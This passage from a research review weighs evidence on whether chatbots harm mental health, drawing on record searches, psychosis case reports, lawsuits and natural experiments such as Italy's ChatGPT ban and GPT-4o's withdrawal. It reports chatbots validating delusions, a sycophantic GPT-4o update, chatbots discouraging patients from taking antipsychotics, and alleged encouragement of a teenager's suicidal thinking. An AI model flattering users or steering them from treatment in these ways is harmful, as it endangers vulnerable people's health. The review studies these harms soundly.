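Comparing model versions could capture a larger effect. Of the chats where Moore and colleagues could identify the model, 81% were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for much of the period, and people may have brought delusions from one model to the next, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o was more dangerous. The researchers say they don't have enough data to compare the two.

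Giving different models the same test avoids these problems. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) presents one for chatbot behaviors linked to delusions. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, and its automated graders judged 92% of the new version's responses acceptable, compared with 27% for the earlier version. Such tests measure what the chatbot writes, so a company would still have to find out whether its users were better off.

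One way to test whether a model harms users is to count users in trouble before and after a company moves everyone to a new model on the same day. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, was a sudden change of this kind. Because users don't choose when the switch happens, gradual changes in who uses the chatbot could not easily explain a jump in the count that day. But a warmer model might encourage people to reveal problems they already had, which would raise the count even if nobody's health had changed.

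Researchers need information from outside the chat because someone who stops mentioning a delusion may have recovered, or may have stopped trusting the chatbot with it. *Who's in Charge?* treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a user from one week to the next. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026) reports interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or role-play. Interviews can show what happened at home and at work, but people who now blame a chatbot may misremember how it began.

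A stronger study would recruit chatbot users before any problems appeared. They would agree to share their logs, answer regular questions about their sleep, beliefs and relationships, and let researchers see their medical records. If someone's first symptoms came before their heavy chatbot use, that use could not have started the illness but could have made it worse.

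## Patient records, case reports and lawsuits

Medical records can show whether a chatbot user became ill, which chat logs often can't. Psychiatrists have searched the records of two large health systems for patients whom chatbots may have harmed, and others have published detailed reports on individual patients. Much of this work concerns psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations.

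### Cases that would have happened anyway

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, reviewed 177 studies of how often adults under 65 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. Their pooled estimate was 26.6 people per 100,000 each year, with a 95% interval of 22.0 to 31.7. If a billion chatbot users had this average risk, then

1,000,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 266,000

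of them would develop a first psychosis each year even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose 5% of users talk to a chatbot for hours a day, and that they too have the average risk. About 13,300 of these heavy users would become psychotic each year by coincidence. A newspaper could print one such story every day for 36 years before it had covered a single year's cases.

The true number could be quite different, because rates vary widely between places and 79% of the studies came from Europe. Young people have a higher risk of psychosis, so a young group of users would have more cases.

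The same arithmetic weakens some of the reassuring evidence. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026) that after reading the news he had expected a wave of patients that never came. If chatbots raised the number of first psychoses by 10%, there would be 26,600 extra cases a year among a billion users, but a clinic that normally sees 50 new patients a year would see 55. Chance typically moves that number by about seven. Torous's experience is therefore evidence against a very large increase but not against a 10% one.

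### What Danish clinicians wrote down

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The team searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read all 181 notes and judged those on 38 patients compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5).

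The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped their mental health, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Clinicians have more reason to write down a problem than a pleasant conversation, so the slightly higher count for harm doesn't show that harm was more common than benefit.

Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots. Only 0.23% of the patients had any note that mentioned one, but far more must have used them, because half of the patients were 27 or younger and ChatGPT was available for more than two years of the period. Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and there probably are many unrecorded cases of harm. But the unrecorded users also include people whom chatbots helped or didn't affect, so the search can't show how risky chatbots are for psychiatric patients.

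Over time, more notes suggested harm. Østergaard thinks part of the increase reflects greater awareness among staff. More patients were also using chatbots, so the number of notes could have risen even if the risk to each user had stayed the same.

### First episodes at a US medical center

Unlike Torous, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. They searched the center's records to find out how common such cases were. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports the results, which Zachary Bergson and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care since December 2022, the researchers classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use.

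An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains how they reached that number. They searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", kept the records of patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and had three people read the notes. This left 73 patients. Besides the 28, 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

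Of the 28 patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences and turn to a chatbot for them. That is plausible, but age could also explain the difference, because younger patients are more likely both to be in a first episode and to use chatbots. Clinicians may also ask new patients more questions about daily life, which would make chatbot use more likely to be recorded.

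The researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. This timing adds very little to the evidence against that model, because chatbot use was growing fast. If use had risen in a straight line from zero over the whole study period, and the risk per user had never changed, about 23 of the 28 cases would still have come after GPT-4o's release.

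### Why heavy users would be at higher risk anyway

Comparing heavy users with light ones would not solve the coincidence problem, because the comparison has the same weakness here as in the loneliness trials. A survey of American adults aged 18 to 25 shows how large the bias could be. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) used a standard screening questionnaire to divide 846 generative AI users into 241 at elevated risk of psychosis and 605 at low risk. A high score suggests someone should see a clinician, but it is not a diagnosis.

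| Share who | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Had "discovered hidden or secret truths" through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| Said AI gave them facts about how others were working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have ever tried generative AI, but they used it more heavily. Among people who used chatbots several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users. Suppose that chatbots are harmless, that each young adult's risk level was the same before they started using them, and that everyone who later becomes psychotic comes from the elevated-risk group. Frequent users would still develop psychosis about 1.8 times as often as the others.

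A one-off survey can't rule out that frequent chatbot use instead raised some people's scores. Some overlap was also inevitable in the last two rows of the table, because the screening questionnaire covers odd beliefs and the AI questions cover odd beliefs involving AI. The survey is better evidence that vulnerable people are bringing these subjects to chatbots than that chatbots are making those people worse.

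### What a good case report adds

When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they ask whether the patient took the drug before the problem began, whether the problem went away when the patient stopped, and whether it came back when the patient started again. They can ask the same questions about a patient's chatbot use. A case report may also include the chat log, which can show whether the chatbot introduced an idea that later became part of a delusion.

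*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that at first seems to pass every test for attributing harm to a chatbot. A 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep. During another sleepless night, she asked it to help find a digital version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. ChatGPT warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could talk to her brother. She recovered, went back to ChatGPT, and relapsed three months later.

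The relapse is much weaker evidence than it looks. Her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder, and she had been sleeping badly while traveling. She was also using GPT-5 by then and found it "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. The log from the first night is better evidence because it shows the chatbot encouraging the delusion as it formed, although her lack of sleep and her medication may have mattered more.

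Other reports have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London man who talked to GPT-4o at length after taking several drugs and came to believe his brain had been perfected. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old in Montreal who called his chatbot "Noah". *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers.

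| Patient | Which came first | What changed during recovery | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Sleep loss, then the chatbot, then delusions | Hospital care, antipsychotic, sleep, no stimulant | Sleep loss, stimulant, existing depression |
| Man, 30s (Shah and Morrin) | Drugs, then mania and long chats together | Hospital care, antipsychotic, sleep, no drugs, no ChatGPT | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol |
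| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Delusions, then heavy chatbot use | Injected antipsychotic, social group, less chatbot use | Psychosis already under way |
| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Three months of chats, then mania | Antipsychotic, home treatment, parents took her phone | Family history, probable viral illness, energy drinks |

All four patients received treatment, so none of the reports can show what giving up the chatbot would have done by itself. Doctors could hardly have withheld treatment to test this, and giving the chatbot back to see whether a patient relapsed would be unethical.

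Sleep loss is harder to interpret than the other possible causes. The 13-year-old said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to her chatbot. If the chatbot kept her awake and the lack of sleep helped trigger her mania, the sleep loss is part of the chatbot's effect, and adjusting for it would remove some of the harm researchers want to measure. But mania also keeps people awake, and someone who is awake at four in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. A record of when she slept and when she chatted, starting before she became ill, would help distinguish these explanations.

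The reports give the clearest evidence of harm where a chatbot influenced a particular decision, because a refusal to take medication is much easier to trace to a piece of advice than a psychosis is to months of conversation. In London, ChatGPT discouraged the patient from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had just prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. In Montreal, Noah encouraged the patient to skip doses, and he improved after his doctors switched him to injections. People with psychosis often refuse medication without a chatbot's encouragement, so the cause isn't certain even in these cases.

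### Cause, accelerant or theme

A patient may have a delusion about ChatGPT that ChatGPT didn't cause. Caldwell and Ho (2025) note in *Machine madness* that delusions often reflect broader themes in society, and earlier patients believed they were receiving messages from radios and televisions. The 28 Vanderbilt patients with no recorded chatbot use also had delusions about AI.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* sets out four roles a chatbot might play. It could be a catalyst that sets off new symptoms, an amplifier that reinforces early ones, a co-author that helps develop the delusional story, or merely the object of the delusion. Using these categories, the Vanderbilt researchers rated 64% of their cases as amplifier and 21% as object, and rarely chose catalyst. However, these ratings are judgments by people reading medical notes. Calling a chatbot an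 amplifier assumes that the patient would have been less ill without it, which the notes don't record.

Suppose the man who sees codes in licence plates goes into hospital in June. His record could be the same under any of the following explanations, which differ only in what would have happened to him without the chatbot.

| What the chatbot did | What would have happened without it | Effect on the yearly number of first psychoses |
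|---|---|---|
| Caused the psychosis | He would have stayed well | Higher for as long as people use such chatbots |
| Brought it forward | He would have become ill a year later | Higher while use is spreading, then back to about normal |
| Made it worse | He would have become ill in June, but less severely | None, though patients may stay ill for longer |
| Supplied the theme | He would have been just as ill, with a different delusion | None |

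The last reading probably explains some cases, but it can't easily explain those where a chatbot argued against treatment. Worsening seems the most plausible reading of the published reports, since most of the patients had other risk factors and several logs show a chatbot reinforcing what they already believed. But *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, says that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

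Østergaard nevertheless argues that we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This warning is reasonable even if the review is right. A patient with schizophrenia loses little by avoiding long conversations with a chatbot about a conspiracy, so a doctor can recommend avoiding them on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to claim that chatbots cause harm.

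Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to study the chat logs of patients with mental illness, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If they include heavy users whose illness did not get worse, they will have the comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked.

### General and specific causation in court

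Lawyers have to prove what caused one person's harm, which is a different task from estimating an average effect. In US cases about toxic substances and drugs, courts usually separate general causation (whether the product can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused this plaintiff's harm).

Many of the best-known chatbot suits concern suicide. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

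Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his misuse of the product. It said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. The same month, seven more suits accused OpenAI of causing four suicides and of drawing three other people into delusions.

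OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is an argument about specific causation, in effect that he might have died even without ChatGPT. The allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family is meant to show that he might otherwise have lived. Neither side can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, so a jury would have to decide which is more likely.

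Statistics can help a jury only if researchers know the relative risk, which is the risk among people exposed to the product divided by the risk they would have had without it. If the product only adds cases, then for a randomly chosen victim,

probability that the product was the cause = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, and the probability that it did is above 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. A US appeals court applied that threshold in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), in which families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects, but other courts have been more flexible.

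The invented chatbot from earlier, which raised the number of users suffering a severe harm from 360,000 to 480,000, has a relative risk of 1.33. The probability that it caused any particular victim's harm is 25%. If all 480,000 sued with no other evidence, all of them would lose, although the chatbot had harmed 120,000 of them.

The formula can also greatly understate harm. If a chatbot made every case of psychosis start a year earlier, the yearly number of new cases would eventually return to about normal. The relative risk would then be close to 1 and the formula would give a probability near zero, even though every patient had lost a year of health because of the chatbot.

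No published study gives a reliable relative risk of psychosis or suicide for chatbot use, so plaintiffs must rely mostly on individual evidence. A log in which a chatbot discourages someone from confiding in a parent can be much stronger evidence than a population average. Plaintiffs also don't have to show that the victim was healthy beforehand. US courts generally hold defendants responsible for harm to unusually vulnerable people, so a company could be liable for making an existing illness worse. It would have a much better defense if the chatbot had only supplied the theme of a delusion.

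The comparison in a lawsuit can also differ from a psychiatrist's. Plaintiffs who argue that a product's design was defective often have to compare it with a safer design. For a chatbot, that could mean asking whether the victim would have lived if the company had made it end conversations about suicide, even if nobody can say what would have happened without the chatbot.

### What discovery can reveal

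In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, a court can force each side to hand over relevant evidence. Researchers cannot force companies to share theirs. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, judges ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. Moore and colleagues had only 4,761 conversations for their study of delusional spirals.

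In an injury case, discovery can establish which model version a person used, what the company's tests had shown before release, and whether employees had raised concerns. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Internal documents could show what OpenAI did with such flags. They could also show how many other users with as many flags came to no harm, which a jury would need to know before treating the flags as a clear warning of his death.

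The most useful evidence a company could have in its files is a randomized comparison of two versions of its chatbot that records what happened to users. Companies often run such tests to see which version people use more. If users of one version also showed more signs of delusions or suicidal planning, that would be far better evidence of general causation than any number of case reports.

But lawyers look for documents that help them win, and they quote the most striking ones. OpenAI complained that the Raines had quoted Adam's chats selectively, and filed fuller transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. Courts often restrict access to the rest of the evidence too. The public might never have learned of Meta's Project Mercury if Meta had settled before the plaintiffs described it in a court filing.

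## Population trends, bans and sudden product changes

Courts and clinicians start with people who have already come to harm. Researchers can also start with a whole population and ask what changed when chatbots became available, or when a government or company suddenly took one away. They can often do this without a company's help, but they need a comparison group and measurements from before the change.

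### Four numbers and an assumption

Suppose one school district gives every pupil a chatbot account in September, and the district next door blocks chatbots. Both districts survey their pupils about loneliness, on a scale up to 100, in the June before and the June after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with chatbots | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| District without | 36 | 40 | +4 |

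Difference-in-differences is the change among the exposed minus the change among the unexposed:

(46 − 40) − (40 − 36) = 2 points

Someone who looked only at the district with chatbots, or who compared the two districts only at the end, would have blamed chatbots for 6 points.

The estimate of 2 points is correct only if, without the chatbots, loneliness would have risen by 4 points in both districts. This is the parallel trends assumption. The districts can start at different levels of loneliness, as long as the change would have been the same. If the district with chatbots also closed its youth clubs that year, the closures could explain the 2 points. Researchers can check whether loneliness changed by similar amounts in the two districts in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more plausible, but not proven.

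The choice of comparison group can decide the result. Several studies reported that people asked each other fewer questions online after ChatGPT's release, with one reporting a fall of 8.3% in Reddit's advice communities. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities whose questions a chatbot could answer with control communities. Posts rose by 5.1% relative to the controls, and the 95% interval ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. In another group of communities, posting had been declining since 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made ChatGPT look responsible for the decline.

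### Words that spread, and what they can't show

Chatbots' clearest effect on a whole population so far has been in language. Researchers can detect it because chatbots overuse particular words, and archives of published writing going back decades provide a baseline that nobody had to plan.

Researchers measure chatbots' effect on writing through excess vocabulary, a method similar to counting excess deaths in an epidemic. They project how often a word would have appeared had its earlier trend continued, then subtract that from how often it did appear. Kobak and colleagues applied this method to millions of biomedical abstracts and found that the use of a small set of words rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, according to the evidence review in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026). The review also cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that up to 22% of computer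 science papers showed signs of chatbot editing by late 2024.

These words are a poor measure of how chatbot use changes from year to year. Geng and Trotta found that several of them became much less frequent in early 2024, after it became widely known that chatbots overuse them, while "significant" kept rising. Authors may have learned to delete words like "delve" without using chatbots any less.

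Yakura and colleagues found that the words also became more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts. They compared the rise with a synthetic control, a comparison series built to match the trend before ChatGPT's release. This is better evidence that ChatGPT caused the rise than the before-and-after podcast counts by Anderson and colleagues, but it assumes that the two series would have kept matching without ChatGPT.

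Kosch and colleagues' study shows how a recent trend can mislead. They analyzed all 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Papers became harder to read, and words typical of chatbots peaked around 2024 and then faded. But the shift toward longer words began before ChatGPT was released. Phrases shared between papers also became more common before then, starting in 2021, and were back to their historical level by 2026. Someone who compared only 2020 with 2024 could easily have concluded that chatbots were making the papers more alike.

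Kosch and colleagues conclude that chatbots accelerated a change already under way. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison conference to show how fast the change would have gone without them. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, which could itself have changed how people wrote.

They also report that vocabulary became more varied, which they count as evidence against homogenization. This evidence is weaker than it seems because several of their measures concern the variety of words within a paper. If a chatbot gave every author the same large vocabulary, those measures would rise even as papers became more alike. The figures on shared phrases measure homogenization more directly and show no lasting convergence.

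Even if people's wording converged permanently, that would not show that their beliefs were converging. Two economists can both use the word "delve" in papers on the minimum wage and reach opposite conclusions. Word counts from published text also mix sentences written by chatbots with sentences written by people, and the writing experiments found signs that a chatbot can change an essay more than it changes the writer's thinking. Researchers could study beliefs using long-running surveys of the public that repeat the same questions every year or two, and check whether the spread of answers has narrowed most among the groups that adopted chatbots fastest.

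### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to measure beliefs more directly by studying what people type to chatbots. They worry about a loop in which a company trains a chatbot on what users say, the chatbot repeats it back, and users become more confident because they take the repetition as independent confirmation. The company then trains the next version on what those users say.

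In their mathematical model, each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight λ₂ relative to the user's own, and the chatbot gives each user's belief a weight λ₁. The whole group becomes certain of something false if

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Below it, everyone eventually finds the truth. The model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between users, and Qiu and colleagues note that people may give each source less weight as a group grows.

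They looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in users' messages, arranged the concepts in a tree, and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of variety is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

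They then tested whether the trend in variety changed slope on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. They reasoned that most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, would not cause a sharp change on exactly those dates. On the main measure, the slope decreased at all three switches they could test.

Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users to check whether the bends only reflected different people arriving. Variety fell after updates in all six versions of this test, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the one using the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

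Even if the bends are real, the loop may not have caused them. The loop requires the new version to have learned from users' recent beliefs, but a new version also differs in what it does well, what it refuses and how it writes. If it became better at school essays, students might bring it more essays on the same few set topics, and variety would fall although nobody had changed their mind. To isolate the loop, researchers would need to compare two new versions that differed only in whether the company had trained them on data from recent users.

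There were also only three switches, so the strength of the result depends heavily on how often the trend bends on days without one. Qiu and colleagues say they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops" and call the evidence preliminary. The drops are a reason to suspect that updates change what people type, but only weak evidence that updates narrow what people believe.

### When people start using chatbots

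Other researchers have followed individuals from before they started using a chatbot to afterwards. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* did this with the Reddit posts of 1,984 people who wrote about "my Replika". It matched them with people who had posted similarly, including users of ChatGPT-style chatbots or voice assistants and people who had not posted about AI. It compared the year before each person's first post in a Replika community with the year after.

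Relative to the three control groups, the share of posts that sounded lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points among Replika users, and the share that sounded suicidal rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. However, the paper's figures for each group suggest that lonely language barely changed among Replika users, and that most of the gap came from a fall in the control groups.

That could mean Replika stopped people from recovering, or it could be a side effect of the matching. Replika users sounded lonelier than most, so the researchers had to find controls who also sounded lonely that year. Some of those controls were probably lonelier than usual and would have sounded less lonely the next year. If Replika users' loneliness was more lasting, the two groups would have followed different trends even without Replika.

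The dates are also a problem, because someone's first post about Replika may come months after they first used it, and something may have prompted the post. In early 2023, for example, Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, which distressed many users. People who joined a forum to complain would appear to have become unhappy after starting to use Replika. Posts in Replika communities also all fall in the "after" year by definition. If the analysis included them, the software that detects lonely language may have flagged posts because they discussed companionship. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out confounding by other life events.

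Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, had more precise dates for when people started using chatbots. Their data came from a panel of Americans who let a company record their desktop browsing, which showed each person's first visit to a chatbot. They counted people as adopters if they had used one three weeks in a row, and 2,041 people had. They compared adopters with people who adopted later, and excluded those who never adopted, who might differ from adopters in too many ways.

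| Time since adoption | Change in weekly searches, from an average of 32.7 |
|---|---|
| Weeks 0–2 | +18.4 (± 2.5) |
| Weeks 3–19 | −0.3 (± 3.6) |
| Weeks 20–47 | −7.1 (± 6.9) |

The early jump is partly an artifact, since people had to be at their computers for three weeks to count as adopters. The later 22% drop appeared only after about 20 weeks, perhaps because people took that long to learn what a chatbot could replace. An eight-week trial, like the one on covert persuasion, would have ended before it appeared.

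Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, show how much the length of follow-up matters. They used browsing records from the same company but followed people for only 12 weeks after they started using a chatbot. They found a brief rise in searches and a longer-lasting rise in the number of websites visited, and concluded that chatbots complement search in the short run. This is compatible with Padilla and colleagues' results, which also showed no drop in searches by week 12.

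The 20-week delay is still uncertain. The margin of error for the later drop runs from almost nothing to 43%. The data ended in October 2023, so only people who had adopted by about June could be included in that estimate, and the later estimates therefore cover a different mix of people from the earlier ones. This is less of a worry because Padilla and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the earliest adopters.

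Another of their estimates suggests that the trends may not always have been parallel. Adopters' weekly requests to online learning platforms fell by 124 relative to the comparison group of later adopters, although they had averaged only 56 before adoption. Requests can't fall below zero, so a drop that large is possible only if adopters' use would otherwise have more than doubled. The margin of error is wide enough to include a believable drop, but the two groups may also have been at different points in the school year.

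People choose when to adopt a chatbot as well as whether to. Gholami and colleagues point out that people may start using one just when their work gets harder, which would lead them to visit more websites anyway. Early adopters also tend to be people who expected to benefit, or who were curious enough to put up with an unreliable product. Someone who gets a chatbot because it comes with a new phone may use it differently. So an estimate that is correct for people who adopted chatbots in 2023 might be wrong for those who adopted them later.

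### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Bans avoid the problem of people choosing whether to use a chatbot, because everyone in the country loses access on the same day. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and let it return about four weeks later. Two teams studied programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
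|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Reported effect of losing ChatGPT | Less experienced users about 10% more likely to be active, for two days | Productivity down 6.4%, use of new programming languages down 8.4% |

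The four-day comparison is from *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and the four-month one is from *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025). Their results differ most for beginners, who did better without ChatGPT in the shorter study but had the largest productivity gains from it in the longer one. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short for software projects, which go through cycles of design, coding and testing. That is a fair criticism, but the studies also covered different countries and measured output differently.

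Small choices in the analysis seem to affect the results too. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported a "sizable but short-lived decline in output" after the same ban and attributed the recovery to Italians finding ways around the block.

Both studies look more precise than they are because they include so many users. There was only one ban, in one country, so the effect of anything else that affected Italian programmers that April would be mixed with the ban's effect, however many programmers the studies included. The averages also cover people who had never used ChatGPT. If a fifth of Italian programmers relied on it, an average drop of 6.4% would mean a 32% drop among them, which is large given that other AI coding tools were still available.

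Bonabi and colleagues treat the use of new programming languages as a sign of learning. But someone can use ChatGPT to produce code in an unfamiliar language without learning to write it, so the 8.4% is weak evidence about unaided skill.

Both teams could study the ban because GitHub had been recording programmers' activity for years. To learn whether a month without ChatGPT made Italians less lonely, researchers would have needed a survey already running in March in Italy and a neighboring country.

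### Outages

Outages are shorter than bans but much more frequent. Their timing has little to do with any one user's mood, although heavy demand can cause them. An outage usually affects users everywhere at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. Researchers could use time zones to create one, since an outage at ten in the morning in London happens at two in the morning in California, when few people would notice. They could then compare how much work people in each place completed that day with how much they usually complete.

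An interruption of a few hours is too short to affect friendships or skills. WildChat's website stopped offering GPT-4 for much longer, from July to November 2023. Qiu and colleagues adjusted for this gap in their analysis. The gap has a serious weakness as a natural experiment, because the logs don't record whether the people who left turned to another chatbot, a friend or nobody.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

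On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. The ban looks like an ideal natural experiment, because 17-year-olds would lose access while 18-year-olds kept it. Researchers could subtract the change in loneliness among 18-year-olds from the change among 17-year-olds.

The way the company introduced the limits makes that harder. It first limited minors to two hours a day, and Fortune (2025) reported that this allowance would shrink over the following weeks, so there was no single cutoff date for a before-and-after comparison. The company also gave minors lists of other teen forums and mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. If those helped, researchers would attribute the benefit to losing the chatbot.

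Many minors may not have lost access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes weak enforcement of the platform's age rules and how easily people could sign up with a false age. Others may have moved to another companion app. Both groups would make the measured effect smaller, just as ChatGPT users do when a study counts them as non-users.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one teenager writes that the app had helped with their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Another account describes a chatbot that continued with sexual language after the user said they were underage. These accounts show that a ban can take away something a teenager valued and also protect teenagers from harm. To find out which was more common, researchers would need answers from the same teenagers before and after 29 October, including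 those who never post about their experience.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users. It scheduled the final shutdown for 13 February 2026.

Huiqian Lai's study of the protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found that people described the change as losing a friend. It covers 1,482 posts, but The Decoder notes that they came from 381 accounts over nine days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that people who wanted the model back cited its style and the quality of its answers as well as emotional support and trust. Both studies are evidence that some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but they can't show how common this was, because people who didn't mind the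 change had no reason to join the protest.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026) analyzed daily data from r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners. It used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and tests for a jump or a change of slope after an event, in this case the release of GPT-5. This improves on a simple before-and-after comparison, but a forum's average mood also depends on who posts. If upset members post five times as often as usual and contented members post as often as before, the average post will be much sadder even if only a few members are upset.

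*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) extends the method by analyzing several disruptions together and using control series to account for wider changes over the same period. A single unrelated event is therefore less likely to explain the result.

Distress at losing GPT-4o also doesn't show that using it caused harm, since people grieve for good friends too. Someone who was miserable in August may have been better off by December. To find out, researchers would have had to follow individual users for months and know which model each was using.

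OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, which created a possible comparison with free users, who stayed without it. Paying users probably use ChatGPT more and may be more attached to it, so researchers would have needed measurements from before August to check whether the two groups had been on parallel trends. The final shutdown offered a better opportunity, because users knew the date in advance. Researchers could have surveyed GPT-4o users and people who had always used another model, once in January and again in the spring, to get before and after figures for both groups. However, some GPT-4o users might already have been upset in January because they knew about the shutdown.

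## Holdouts and staged releases: designs, sample sizes and limits

Researchers who study a ban or a sudden product change have to find a comparison group afterwards. A company can create one in advance by choosing at random which users get the change. OpenAI did this before its GPT-4o update of April 2025, but still released a chatbot so sycophantic that it had to withdraw it within days. The test didn't prevent this because OpenAI had measured how much people liked the new version. Nothing suggests that the random assignment went wrong.

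### How a flattering update passed its tests

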